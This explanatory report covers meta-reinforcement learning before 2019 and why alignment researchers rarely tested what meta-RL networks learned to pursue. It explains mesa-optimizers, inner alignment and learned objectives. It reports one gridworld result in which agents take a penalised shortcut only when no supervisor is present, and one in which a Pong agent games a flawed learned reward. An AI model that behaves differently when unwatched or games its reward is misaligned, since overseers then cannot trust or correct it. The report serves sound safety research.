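# Why alignment researchers before 2019 rarely experimented on meta-reinforcement learning

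## Background: learned optimization and the alignment field before 2019

In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), researchers train an agent on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. In the version most relevant here, the agent is a recurrent neural network that, after training, still improves at an unfamiliar task even though its weights no longer change. The current wave of this work began with papers that appeared in November 2016.

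AI alignment is the effort to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. In this report, an alignment researcher is anyone who had that as a stated aim, regardless of employer. Before 2019, these researchers hardly studied networks that come out of training with their own way of learning. Such networks seem an obvious subject for them, since some worried that training might produce a system with goals of its own. Explaining why they were hardly studied requires some vocabulary from alignment and meta-reinforcement learning, and a rough idea of who was working on alignment at the time.

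### Reinforcement learning, and learning inside a network

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. The agent's policy is its rule for acting. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function that takes the state of the environment and returns a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return over an episode, which is one run of the task:

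$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A bandit task, in which an agent chooses between levers, or "arms", is about the smallest example. Suppose there are two arms: the left one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the right one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4. The agent has 100 pulls and knows neither probability. Always pulling left would yield a total reward of 70 on average, and pulling at random would yield 55. The agent has to use some pulls to find out which arm is better, but each pull of the worse arm lowers its expected total by 0.3.

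Ordinary reinforcement learning on this one bandit would teach the agent to pull left, which is no use on another bandit where the right arm pays more. Meta-RL trains the agent on many different bandits instead. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) drew new payout probabilities between 0 and 1 for each episode and kept them constant for 100 pulls. Across many such episodes, a fixed preference for one arm earns nothing extra, but a good strategy for finding the better arm earns more.

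A neural network can store what it learns in its weights or, if it is recurrent, in its activations. The weights are the strengths of the network's connections. Training changes them, usually by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments, each in a direction that should improve the score. The activations are the values the network computes from its current input through those connections, and they change at every step, whether or not the network is being trained. In a recurrent network, some activations from one step feed into the next, giving the network a running memory.

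Wang and colleagues gave their network three inputs at each pull of the bandit: its last action, the reward that followed, and the number of the trial. After training, the experimenter freezes the weights, clears the memory and presents a new bandit. If the network pulls left and gets nothing, the zero reward changes its activations and makes it more likely to pull right next. For a player who initially considers every payout probability equally likely, the correct estimate for an arm is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), so one loss lowers the estimate from 1/2 to 1/3 and one win raises it to 2/3. The player needs to remember only four counts, the wins and pulls on each arm. A network that plays this game well must hold something equivalent to those counts in its activations, although nobody programmed it to.

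Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, called this learning in activations "fast", to distinguish it from the "slow" learning that adjusts the weights. Beck and colleagues use the terms inner loop and outer loop for much the same division. The division is partly a matter of description, since both kinds of learning happen in a single network. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, notes that in the method of Duan and colleagues the weights update only after a whole block of episodes on one task, while the hidden state adapts throughout the block, and that one can separate the two stages only in theory.

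### Optimizers that training produces

Most of the alignment field's vocabulary for learned optimization comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through possible weights. A bottle cap does not, because its designer did the searching for a shape that would keep the water in. Hubinger and colleagues say that most image classifiers are not optimizers either. Under their definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it works internally, so good results alone do not show that it is one.

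The training process that selects a network's weights is the base optimizer, and the score it uses is the base objective. The trained network may itself be an optimizer in the sense just given. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level down instead of up), and they call the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. The mesa-optimizer is the whole network, and they warn against picturing it as a small agent inside the network.

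Programmers write the base objective, or at least choose it. Nobody writes the mesa-objective. It is whatever training happened to find that performed well. For an idealized mesa-optimizer that always acts optimally by its own lights, the relation is:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\right], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

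Training selects the weights θ by how well the resulting policy scores on the base objective. The policy maximizes whatever mesa-objective those weights encode. Training therefore affects the mesa-objective only through the policy's behavior, and two mesa-objectives that produce the same behavior on the training tasks lead to the same score.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary agent in a maze. The agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things therefore earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, both navigate competently but go to different places. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers wanted. Some of these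 ideas had circulated earlier under the name "optimization daemon", which, according to the discussion forum LessWrong, comes from a text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably from 2016.

The standard illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on more of their genes, so it serves as the base optimizer, and genetic fitness is the base objective. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out routines that selection has fixed in them. Humans also make plans, to get things such as food, company and comfort. Very few people care how common their genes are in the population, and some decide to have no children, which is close to the worst outcome by the base objective.

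Selection might have arrived at these substitutes because acting on them takes far less reasoning. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain will avoid stubbing its toe without working that out.

Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison between evolution and gradient descent as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. They point out that evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets each of a network's weights directly. They suggest that the indirect route puts pressure on evolution to find compact solutions, such as a general planner. The human case therefore makes it believable that one optimizer can produce another with different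 aims, but it is little evidence of how often gradient descent would do so.

### Why a network that learns looked relevant

Recurrent meta-RL has the same structure. Gradient descent is the base optimizer, and reward across the whole series of tasks is the base objective. Training produces a procedure that nobody wrote and that keeps working after training stops. Hubinger and colleagues cited both 2016 papers and judged that this kind of research came closer to producing mesa-optimizers than anything else in machine learning at the time.

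Their theory gives some grounds for that judgment. They expect mesa-optimizers to be more likely where a network has memory, which recurrent networks do, and where the tasks vary a lot. For the effect of variety they offer a small model. Suppose training has a total amount P of optimization to spend, there are N kinds of situation that each need a policy of their own, and it costs f(x) to find a network that can do an amount x of optimizing for itself in each situation. The optimization that reaches each situation is then:

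$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Each additional unit of x adds a full unit in every situation and takes away only f′(x)/N. Shifting work into the network therefore helps until f′(x) equals N (or until P runs out), and that point comes later when the tasks are more varied. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It also fits a two-armed bandit rather badly, because there are only two arms to settle on, however much the payout chances vary.

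A network can nevertheless learn without pursuing an objective, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Training might in effect store a table that says which arm to pull for every combination of the four counts. A network that used this table would adapt to each new bandit, and with the right entries it would play as well as possible. But it would not search as it played, and it would contain no objective. Training would have used the objective earlier, to fill in the table. Another network might estimate the value of each arm, look ahead over possible sequences of pulls and choose the best. The two networks could make exactly the same choices on every bandit.

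Later findings about the inside of such networks do not settle the matter. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that the activations work as belief states, which summarize what the agent has found out so far about its task, and several illustrative experiments supported this proposal. But a belief about which arm gives reward is not yet an aim, and both the table and the planner would need such a belief.

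The definition itself raises a further difficulty. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, but they add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. A researcher in 2017 who found search inside a meta-RL network would still have had to argue that the network had a coherent objective. This did not make the networks a bad place to look for learned goals, but it does mean that the 2016 papers had not shown a learned goal by showing a learned learning procedure.

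### Who worked on alignment between 2014 and 2018

The field was small, and most of what is relevant to meta-RL involves five groups. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) is the best overview of the field from that time and compares the main organizations' research agendas.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the most theoretical of the alignment groups. Its main agenda, agent foundations, dealt with the mathematics of idealized agents, including decision theory and how to reason without knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs. In 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, framed in terms of machine learning.

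The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and its work combined philosophy with mathematics and computer science. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the institute took on technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped start a worldwide discussion of the risks of AI.

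The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years (Open Philanthropy, 2016) was for work on value alignment, such as inferring what people want from what they do.

OpenAI and DeepMind both built AI systems and had people working on safety. Everitt and colleagues credit both laboratories with agendas that turned fairly abstract worries into concrete machine learning problems. In 2016, OpenAI researchers and their co-authors wrote about side effects, safe exploration and supervising systems on a large scale. DeepMind's 2017 agenda included agents that exploit flaws in their reward and agents that resist interruption.

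At least some alignment researchers very likely knew about the 2016 meta-RL papers. Duan and colleagues worked at Berkeley and OpenAI, and Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, so three of the five groups shared an institution with people who wrote those papers. One of them, Pieter Abbeel, is also on Open Philanthropy's list of the co-principal investigators and collaborators with whom Russell set up CHAI.

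Three dates mark out the period in question:

- November 2016: Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues release the first papers on recurrent meta-RL with deep networks.
- May 2018: *Nature Neuroscience* publishes a DeepMind theory that part of the brain works in a similar way, which Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, explain for general readers.
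- June 2019: Hubinger and colleagues publish *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

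## What the meta-RL experiments of 2016 to 2018 showed

The two papers of November 2016 and the *Nature Neuroscience* paper of May 2018 all use the same training method, and in each the trained network kept learning with its weights frozen. The researchers chose different tasks, and the results are stronger on some than on others.

### How the training works

The experimenter starts with a distribution of tasks, such as all two-armed bandits with payout probabilities between 0 and 1. Training then repeats these steps:

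1. The program draws a task from the distribution and resets the network's internal state.
2. At each step the network receives its last action and the reward that followed, plus anything it can observe about the task. It updates its internal state and picks an action.
3. The internal state carries over from step to step until the task ends.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward, and a new task begins.

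Only the weights last from one task to the next. Whatever is true of bandits in general therefore has to end up in the weights, while whatever is true of the bandit at hand has to go into the activations. The training objective is:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t \,\middle|\, M, \pi_\theta\right]\right]$$

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

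θ stands for all the network's weights, M for a task, and p(M) for the distribution that supplies the tasks. The network spends T steps on each task and earns reward $r_t$ at step t, and γ discounts later rewards as before. The inner average is over randomness within one task, and the outer average is over tasks. In the second line, the function f computes the network's internal state $h_t$ from the previous state, the current observation $x_t$, the last action $a_{t-1}$ and the last reward $r_{t-1}$. The policy π gives the probability of each action given $h_t$.

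The sum covers the network's whole time on a task, so a pull that yields little reward can still increase it by helping to identify the better arm. Training therefore encourages exploration without an added bonus, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* points out. Beck and colleagues give a more general objective in which the first K episodes on a task do not count. A network trained on that objective can take more risks when exploring, because bad results in those episodes do not reduce the sum.

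The network is not told which task it is facing. Beck and colleagues cite the standard result that in such problems the best policy depends on the history of observations, or on an adequate summary of it, so successful training has to produce a network that adapts. This result does not establish whether gradient descent will produce such a network, how well the network will play, or what kind of computation it will use. The experiments mostly measured how well the networks played.

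The idea was also older than 2016. Wang and colleagues credit Hochreiter and colleagues, who in 2001 trained recurrent networks that could learn with fixed weights, and cite work on fixed-weight learning from as early as 1990. The 2001 networks received the correct answer after each step, whereas the 2016 networks received only a reward for their actions, so they also had to learn how to explore.

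### A two-armed bandit by hand

Suppose a player has won two of three pulls on the left arm and has never tried the right arm. The rule given earlier, (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), puts the left arm at 3/5 and the right arm at 1/2. With one pull remaining, the player should pull left.

With N pulls remaining, the player could pull left every time and expect a total of 3N/5. Alternatively, the player could try the right arm once. There is a 1/2 chance of a win, which would raise the estimate for the right arm to 2/3, and the player would then stay with it. A loss would lower the estimate to 1/3, and the player would go back to the left arm. The expected total of this second plan is:

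$$\frac{1}{2} + (N-1)\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{3}{5}\right) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{19}{30}(N-1)$$

Subtracting 3N/5 leaves the gain from trying the right arm:

$$\frac{N-1}{30} - \frac{1}{10}$$

The trial pull lowers the player's expected reward by 1/10 immediately and raises it by 1/30 on each later pull. It breaks even with four pulls remaining, including the trial, and increases the expected total with five or more. With 97 pulls remaining in a game of 100, it raises the expected total for those pulls from 58.2 to about 61.3. A player who already knew which arm was better would expect 67.9, so a single trial pull achieves about a third of the possible gain.

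A better plan would try the right arm several times and keep reconsidering. With two arms, a computer can find the best plan exactly by working backwards from the last pull through the roughly 4.4 million combinations of wins and losses the player might face. According to Wang and colleagues, the exact calculation is infeasible for most bandit problems.

The network has to approximate this best plan. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that if training reaches its optimum, the network mimics the Bayes-optimal policy, the one that does best on average given the starting beliefs. In a DeepMind review of networks that learn through memory, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) similarly describe these networks as behaving as if they had a probabilistic model. A network that works like the lookup table described earlier could also behave this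 way.

### How well the networks played bandits

Wang and colleagues used a network of 48 LSTM units, a common type of recurrent unit with gates that control what it keeps in memory. They trained it on 20,000 of the 100-pull bandits described earlier, froze the weights and tested it on 300 new ones. Their measure was cumulative regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse arm:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^{*} - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

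Here μ* is the payout probability of the better arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the arm the network pulled at step t.

The network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two bandit methods designed by people, but higher regret than a third, the Gittins index. Thompson sampling draws a random guess for each arm from the current beliefs about it and pulls the arm with the highest guess. UCB adds a bonus to the estimates of arms it has seldom pulled. The Gittins index gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it.

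When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, it performed at chance level. Because the weights were frozen, this is good evidence that the learning happens in the activations and depends on the network receiving its rewards as input. The test does not show what procedure the activations carry out.

The comparison also favors the network somewhat. Wang and colleagues tried 100 random settings of the learning rate and discount factor and plotted the average of the best five. They picked those five using half of the test bandits and measured their performance on the other half, so the scores don't just reflect luck. But they show how a well-tuned network performs, rather than a typical one.

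Duan and colleagues tested larger bandits, with 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls. Their network had 256 units of a similar type. They also searched for the best settings for each of the hand-designed methods that had any to tune, which makes the comparison fairer. These are some of the average total rewards over 1,000 bandits:

| Bandit | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Trained network |
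|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 arms, 500 pulls | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network slightly outscored the Gittins index in some of the shorter games. Duan and colleagues describe the index as optimal for an endless game with discounted rewards, and they had to approximate it, so it was not necessarily the best strategy in these games. A network trained on games of exactly 100 pulls can fit its exploration to that length.

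In the longest game with 50 arms, the network improved on random play by about 88% as much as the Gittins index did. Duan and colleagues wanted to know whether the network was too simple for the better strategy or training had failed to find it. They trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices, and it then played as well as the index, so the network could carry out a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

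The pattern was similar on small random worlds with ten states and five actions. After ten episodes in a new world, the network had earned an average total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. After 100 episodes it was behind, with 1,913.7 compared with 1,973.9.

### Strategies that fit the training tasks

The independent arms of these bandits leave a network little structure to exploit, and Wang and colleagues were more interested in tasks that have some. In one set of bandits, the two payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a win on the left arm was also evidence that the right arm paid out less often. Networks trained on these linked arms did about as well on them as the Gittins index, and better than networks trained on independent arms. They did worse on bandits with independent arms, because their way of learning assumed a link that was not there.

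Another of their experiments used eleven arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the good arm changed from episode to episode. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm was the good one. A player who searches the first ten arms one by one averages a total of 11. A player who pulls the eleventh arm first gets 0.55 on average and then 5 on each of the four remaining pulls, for a total of 20.55. The trained network had learned to give up reward for information. It pulled the eleventh arm once and then went straight to the good one.

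In bandit tasks where the payouts drifted, the network changed how fast it learned, giving more weight to recent results when the payouts changed quickly. Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018, *Nature Neuroscience*) repeated this with a task that other researchers had given to people. The learning rates they inferred from the trained network's behavior were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 they had set for the training algorithm. About 37% of the network's units tracked how unstable the payouts were. So by 2018 researchers were already looking inside these networks for particular variables, though these were variables that mattered to neuroscience.

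Networks were harder to train on tasks with images. Wang and colleagues adapted a 1949 experiment in which the psychologist Harry Harlow offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After practicing with many different pairs, the monkeys needed only one try to know which object to pick. The networks had to choose between pairs of photographs on a simulated screen, and the successful ones also needed only one try. But even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached top performance, and with a simpler network 26% did. In the 2018 version, 14 of 50 networks succeeded.

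Duan and colleagues had their agent look for a target in a small 3D maze twice in a row. In the best training run, its successful searches averaged 52.4 steps the first time and 39.1 the second. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

Wang and colleagues also pointed out that other groups had trained recurrent agents on mazes where the goal moved between episodes, without calling it meta-learning. They thought those agents almost certainly learned in their activations too. If so, researchers in 2016 had more networks of this kind to study than just those labeled "meta-RL".

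### The two-step task and model-based behavior

The result on the two-step task bears most directly of these on whether such networks plan. Neuroscientists use this task to distinguish model-free learners, which repeat actions that led to reward, from model-based learners, which use their knowledge of how the task works to work out the best action.

In the version that Wang and Kurth-Nelson used, the agent first chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to state X 80% of the time and to state Y otherwise, and action 2 has the reverse probabilities. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Before each round, there is a 2.5% chance that the two reward probabilities swap.

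Suppose the agent chooses action 1, lands in Y, which is the less likely outcome, and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose action 1 again. A model-based learner switches to action 2, because the reward is evidence that Y is the good state and action 2 is more likely to lead there. If X and Y were equally likely to be the good state beforehand, the probability that it is Y is now 0.9. Ignoring the small chance of a swap, action 2 then has an expected reward of about 0.69, compared with 0.31 for action 1.

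The trained network switched. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had trained eight copies, each with 48 units, for 10,000 episodes of 100 rounds, and they froze the weights before testing. The training algorithm was model-free, so the network had acquired a different kind of learning from the one that trained it.

The 2016 paper reported the same outcome from a simpler version of this experiment. Wang and colleagues cautioned that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way, and they suspected that their network did this. For example, a network could learn the fixed response "after a reward in Y, choose action 2" without looking ahead.

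The 2018 paper had more evidence. Wang and Kurth-Nelson analyzed how the network's choices depended on the previous several rounds and concluded that the pattern ruled out one model-free explanation. They also examined the network's prediction errors, the differences between the reward it predicted and the reward it received. These errors closely matched those of a planning algorithm that was given the task's structure (r² = 0.89), and had almost no relation to the part of a model-free learner's errors that the planner did not share.

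This is good evidence that the network tracked which state was currently the good one, but weaker evidence that it planned. A network that held the right belief about X and Y, and had learned one response and one expected reward for each belief, would make the same choices and prediction errors without planning. "Model-based" here describes a pattern of behavior, and researchers later disputed whether such behavior could ever reveal an objective inside a network.

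### What a minimal experiment cost

The basic bandit experiment was small. Wang and colleagues trained a 48-unit network for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, or two million pulls, in a single thread. A standard network of that size has about 10,000 weights, far too few to store a separate answer for each of the game's 4.4 million situations, so it has to learn a more compact rule. They tried 100 settings, which multiplied the computation by 100, but someone who copied their published settings could skip most of that. Duan and colleagues used far more computation on their larger bandits, with up to 1,000 rounds of training and a batch size of 250,000.

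Outsiders could repeat the small version within about two months of the papers' release. Juliani described a reimplementation in *Learning Policies For Learning Policies* (January 2017) and released the code. The agent learned bandits with linked arms in 20,000 episodes. In a variant where the reward followed a color instead of a position, it trained for hours with no visible progress, then went from random to nearly perfect play within about 5,000 episodes. By the end of 2024, other programmers had made 109 copies of the code to work from, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

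Michaël Trazzi later built on that code to repeat the two-step task, and wrote about it for the machine learning platform FloydHub. An ordinary processor was enough, but for more than four hours he couldn't tell whether the network was learning. In *two-step-task*, the repository for this work, Trazzi and Yasmine Hamdani report that their eight networks closely matched the published result, though they needed 20,000 episodes instead of 10,000. In an earlier attempt, the network had learned much more slowly because its inputs were slightly different. Trazzi also tried the Harlow task, but even a simplified version took about three days of training, and the best network reached only about 40% of the maximum score.

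Computing power was therefore not much of an obstacle to the bandit and two-step experiments, though the tasks with images were a bigger undertaking. The small experiments mainly required time from someone who could program and debug reinforcement learning, which is easy to get subtly wrong. Such a person could probably have had a working bandit network within days. Finding out what the network was computing would have taken longer, but it had only 48 units, so a researcher could at least look at all of them.

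### What the researchers wanted from it

Duan and colleagues wanted reinforcement learning that needs less experience. They pointed out that the best systems of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of nonstop play to master an Atari game, while a human player had needed two hours. They hoped to get better learning algorithms by training them instead of designing them. Wang and colleagues also wanted agents that need less data, and that adapt to changing tasks as flexibly as people do.

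In the 2018 paper, Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed that dopamine acts as a training signal, slowly adjusting connections in the prefrontal cortex until it becomes a second learning system that works through its activity. Their six simulations reproduced results from experiments on monkeys, rats and people. In a summary for general readers, Wang and colleagues said they hoped that findings about brain circuits would suggest better designs for learning agents.

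In meta-RL, the learned procedure can differ from the algorithm that produced it. An alignment researcher might have worried about this, but Wang and colleagues saw it as the main attraction, because it lets the learned procedure exploit the structure of its tasks and learn faster.

### Meta-RL in 2025 and 2026

Meta-RL has since become an established part of machine learning. Beck and colleagues found that much of the literature dates from after 2016 and most of it appeared at three large machine learning conferences. They describe a trade-off, already visible in the bandit experiments, in which the trained agent learns new tasks quickly but takes much more data to train than ordinary reinforcement learning does, and may do badly on tasks unlike those it trained on.

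Researchers have scaled the approach up considerably. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, traces the work that led to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a 2023 system that adapts rapidly to new tasks. Other researchers use meta-learning to discover algorithms for training networks. In 2025 Oh and colleagues reported in *Nature* that one such algorithm, which they had refined on Atari games, outperformed algorithms designed by people, including on some tasks not used to develop it.

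Learning in activations is also no longer a specialist topic. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that such learning needs only four things: observations related to reward, observations related to past actions, some form of memory, and a variety of tasks. Most reinforcement learning supplies all four. Conjecture also equates learning in activations with in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a new task from their input text. Neuromatch now uses the two-armed bandit to introduce meta-RL in a course on neuroscience and AI.

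## What exactly was missing, and how an explanation of it can be tested

Alignment researchers did run experiments between 2016 and 2018, but they hardly ever tested what a meta-RL network had learned to pursue. By 2018, some were using meta-learning as a tool for safety, for example to infer a person's goals from a few demonstrations, and others were studying different safety problems in deep RL, which is reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. The explanation therefore can't simply be that alignment researchers ignored machine learning.

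### The missing experiment

An experiment would fill the gap if an alignment researcher ran it by the end of 2018, on a network that reinforcement learning had trained to learn in its activations, to find out what that network pursued.

These conditions exclude some work that came close. People had been writing about optimization daemons since about 2016, but that work was theoretical. Wang and Kurth-Nelson looked inside meta-RL networks in 2018, but for variables that matter to neuroscience. Measuring a network's reward is not enough either, because networks with different goals can earn the same reward in training.

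The missing experiment could have been quite small. Suppose a researcher trains a recurrent network on two-armed bandits, as Wang and colleagues did, but adds a light that flashes exactly when an arm pays out. The network receives both the reward and the flash as inputs. After training, the researcher freezes the weights and presents a bandit whose left arm often pays out but never triggers the flash, and whose right arm often triggers the flash but never pays out. The network will settle on the left arm if the learning in its activations follows the reward, and on the right arm if it follows the flash.

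Both kinds of network would have earned the same reward in training, so nobody could have known the result in advance. The test would give evidence about what the learned procedure treats as success, though it would not show whether the network searches or represents an objective. Training would take about as much compute as the original bandit experiment.

### Experiments on other safety problems

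One prominent line of work dealt with goals that are hard to write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A separate network learned to predict these judgments by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip, and the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is:

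$$\hat{P}(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%.

With 700 comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

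In one check relevant to unintended goals, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the predictor captured only part of the true reward. On the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, so the volleys went on and on. This was a failure of outer alignment, because the agent was maximizing the reward it received and the fault was in that reward. Each agent also had only one task to master, so it had little need for a learning procedure of its own.

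*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced eight small environments for testing safety problems, each on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent receives a reward, while a second score, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers want. In four of the environments the two scores differ. In one of these, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and nothing if the supervisor is absent. The designers wanted the agent to avoid the shortcut either way. Both tested agents learned to take it when the supervisor was absent, as the reward encouraged. This experiment again concerns a goal that people wrote, not one that arose in training.

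In the other four environments the two scores agree, and the agent faces some other difficulty. The distributional shift environment, where the test differs from the training, is the most relevant here. The agent learns to reach a goal by crossing a bridge over lava, and in the test the bridge has moved by one cell. Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. In the test they averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5. An agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, so one that bumps into a wall for all 100 steps gets −100. Some of the agents did that, and others ran straight at the lava.

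An agent that fails in this way has lost its competence, so researchers can learn little about its goal from the failure. To learn what an agent pursues in a new situation, they need it to stay competent there but pursue an unintended goal, a pattern later called goal misgeneralization.

These agents also lacked both of the main ingredients of recurrent meta-RL. Their networks had no memory, and they trained on a single layout of the lava world. Leike and colleagues used one layout deliberately, because training on many would have made the test layout another example of the same kind, and passing the test would not have required strong generalization. That was sensible for a test of robustness, but it left out the variety of tasks that pushes a network to learn how to learn.

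Another of the environments contains a two-armed bandit, in which the agent chooses between two boxes and one holds a reward. In one room the reward's location is random. In a second, a friendly program guesses which box the agent will choose and puts the reward there. In a third, a hostile program puts it in the box the agent seems least likely to choose. Leike and colleagues trained their agents on each room separately to make evaluation easier, and compared them with the best fixed policy because the networks had no memory. A recurrent network that played many rounds in all three rooms, without being able to see which room it was in, would have been a meta-RL agent. So by November 2017 safety researchers at DeepMind already had a suitable task and working training code for a meta-RL experiment, but they were asking a different question.

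### Meta-learning as a tool

Two Berkeley papers from May 2018 applied meta-learning to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behavior. A few demonstrations are consistent with many reward functions, even one that is zero everywhere, since it makes every behavior equally good. Demonstrations of related tasks can narrow down which reward function is correct.

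Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to infer rewards from images. Their method looks for starting weights θ from which the network can adapt to a new task with very little data:

$$\phi_{T} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} L_{T}^{\text{train}}(\theta), \qquad \min_{\theta} \sum_{T} L_{T}^{\text{test}}(\phi_{T})$$

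The loss L measures how badly a reward function explains the demonstrations of task T. The first formula adapts the weights to a few demonstrations with a gradient step of size α. The second formula sets θ so that the adapted weights $\phi_T$ also explain other demonstrations of the same task.

This is not the kind of meta-learning that raised the worry about learned goals, because Xu and colleagues wrote down both the rule for learning within a task, gradient descent, and the loss it reduces. Training determines only the starting point. In a recurrent meta-RL network, nobody writes the rule for learning within a task or specifies an objective for it. The 2019 version of their paper cites the two 2016 papers on recurrent meta-RL as examples of memory-based methods and leaves a thorough comparison of meta-learning approaches to future work.

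Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first tested their method on a small grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One simulated demonstrator liked silver, a second liked gold and a third liked both. The method had 1,000 demonstrations from each of two demonstrators and a few from the third, and it penalized reward estimates that were far from the average of all three. It needed only two demonstrations from the third to find a near-optimal policy in all five runs. The ordinary method, which used only the third demonstrator's data, needed at least 50 even in its best run.

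They then tried meta-learning on simulated robots using Reptile, which repeatedly adapts a network to one task at a time and moves the starting weights part of the way toward the adapted weights. The underlying single-task method did poorly even with plenty of demonstrations, so the meta-learned version did too.

Both papers use meta-learning as a tool to try to infer a demonstrator's goals, and neither studies the network's own goals. They are still evidence against one simple explanation of the gap, that people who worked on specifying goals for AI had never heard of meta-learning. Some of those people, at least at Berkeley, were using it within eighteen months of the first papers on recurrent meta-RL.

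*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) is harder to classify. The researchers trained an observer network on the behavior of many agents so that it could predict a new agent's behavior after watching it. The observer's weights store what the agents in the training set have in common. The observer represents what it learns about a particular agent in an "agent embedding", which it computes from its observations of that agent. Like a meta-RL network, it learns about each new case without changing its weights. Some of the agents it watched were trained with deep RL, and the observer learned implicitly that such agents can have false beliefs about their surroundings.

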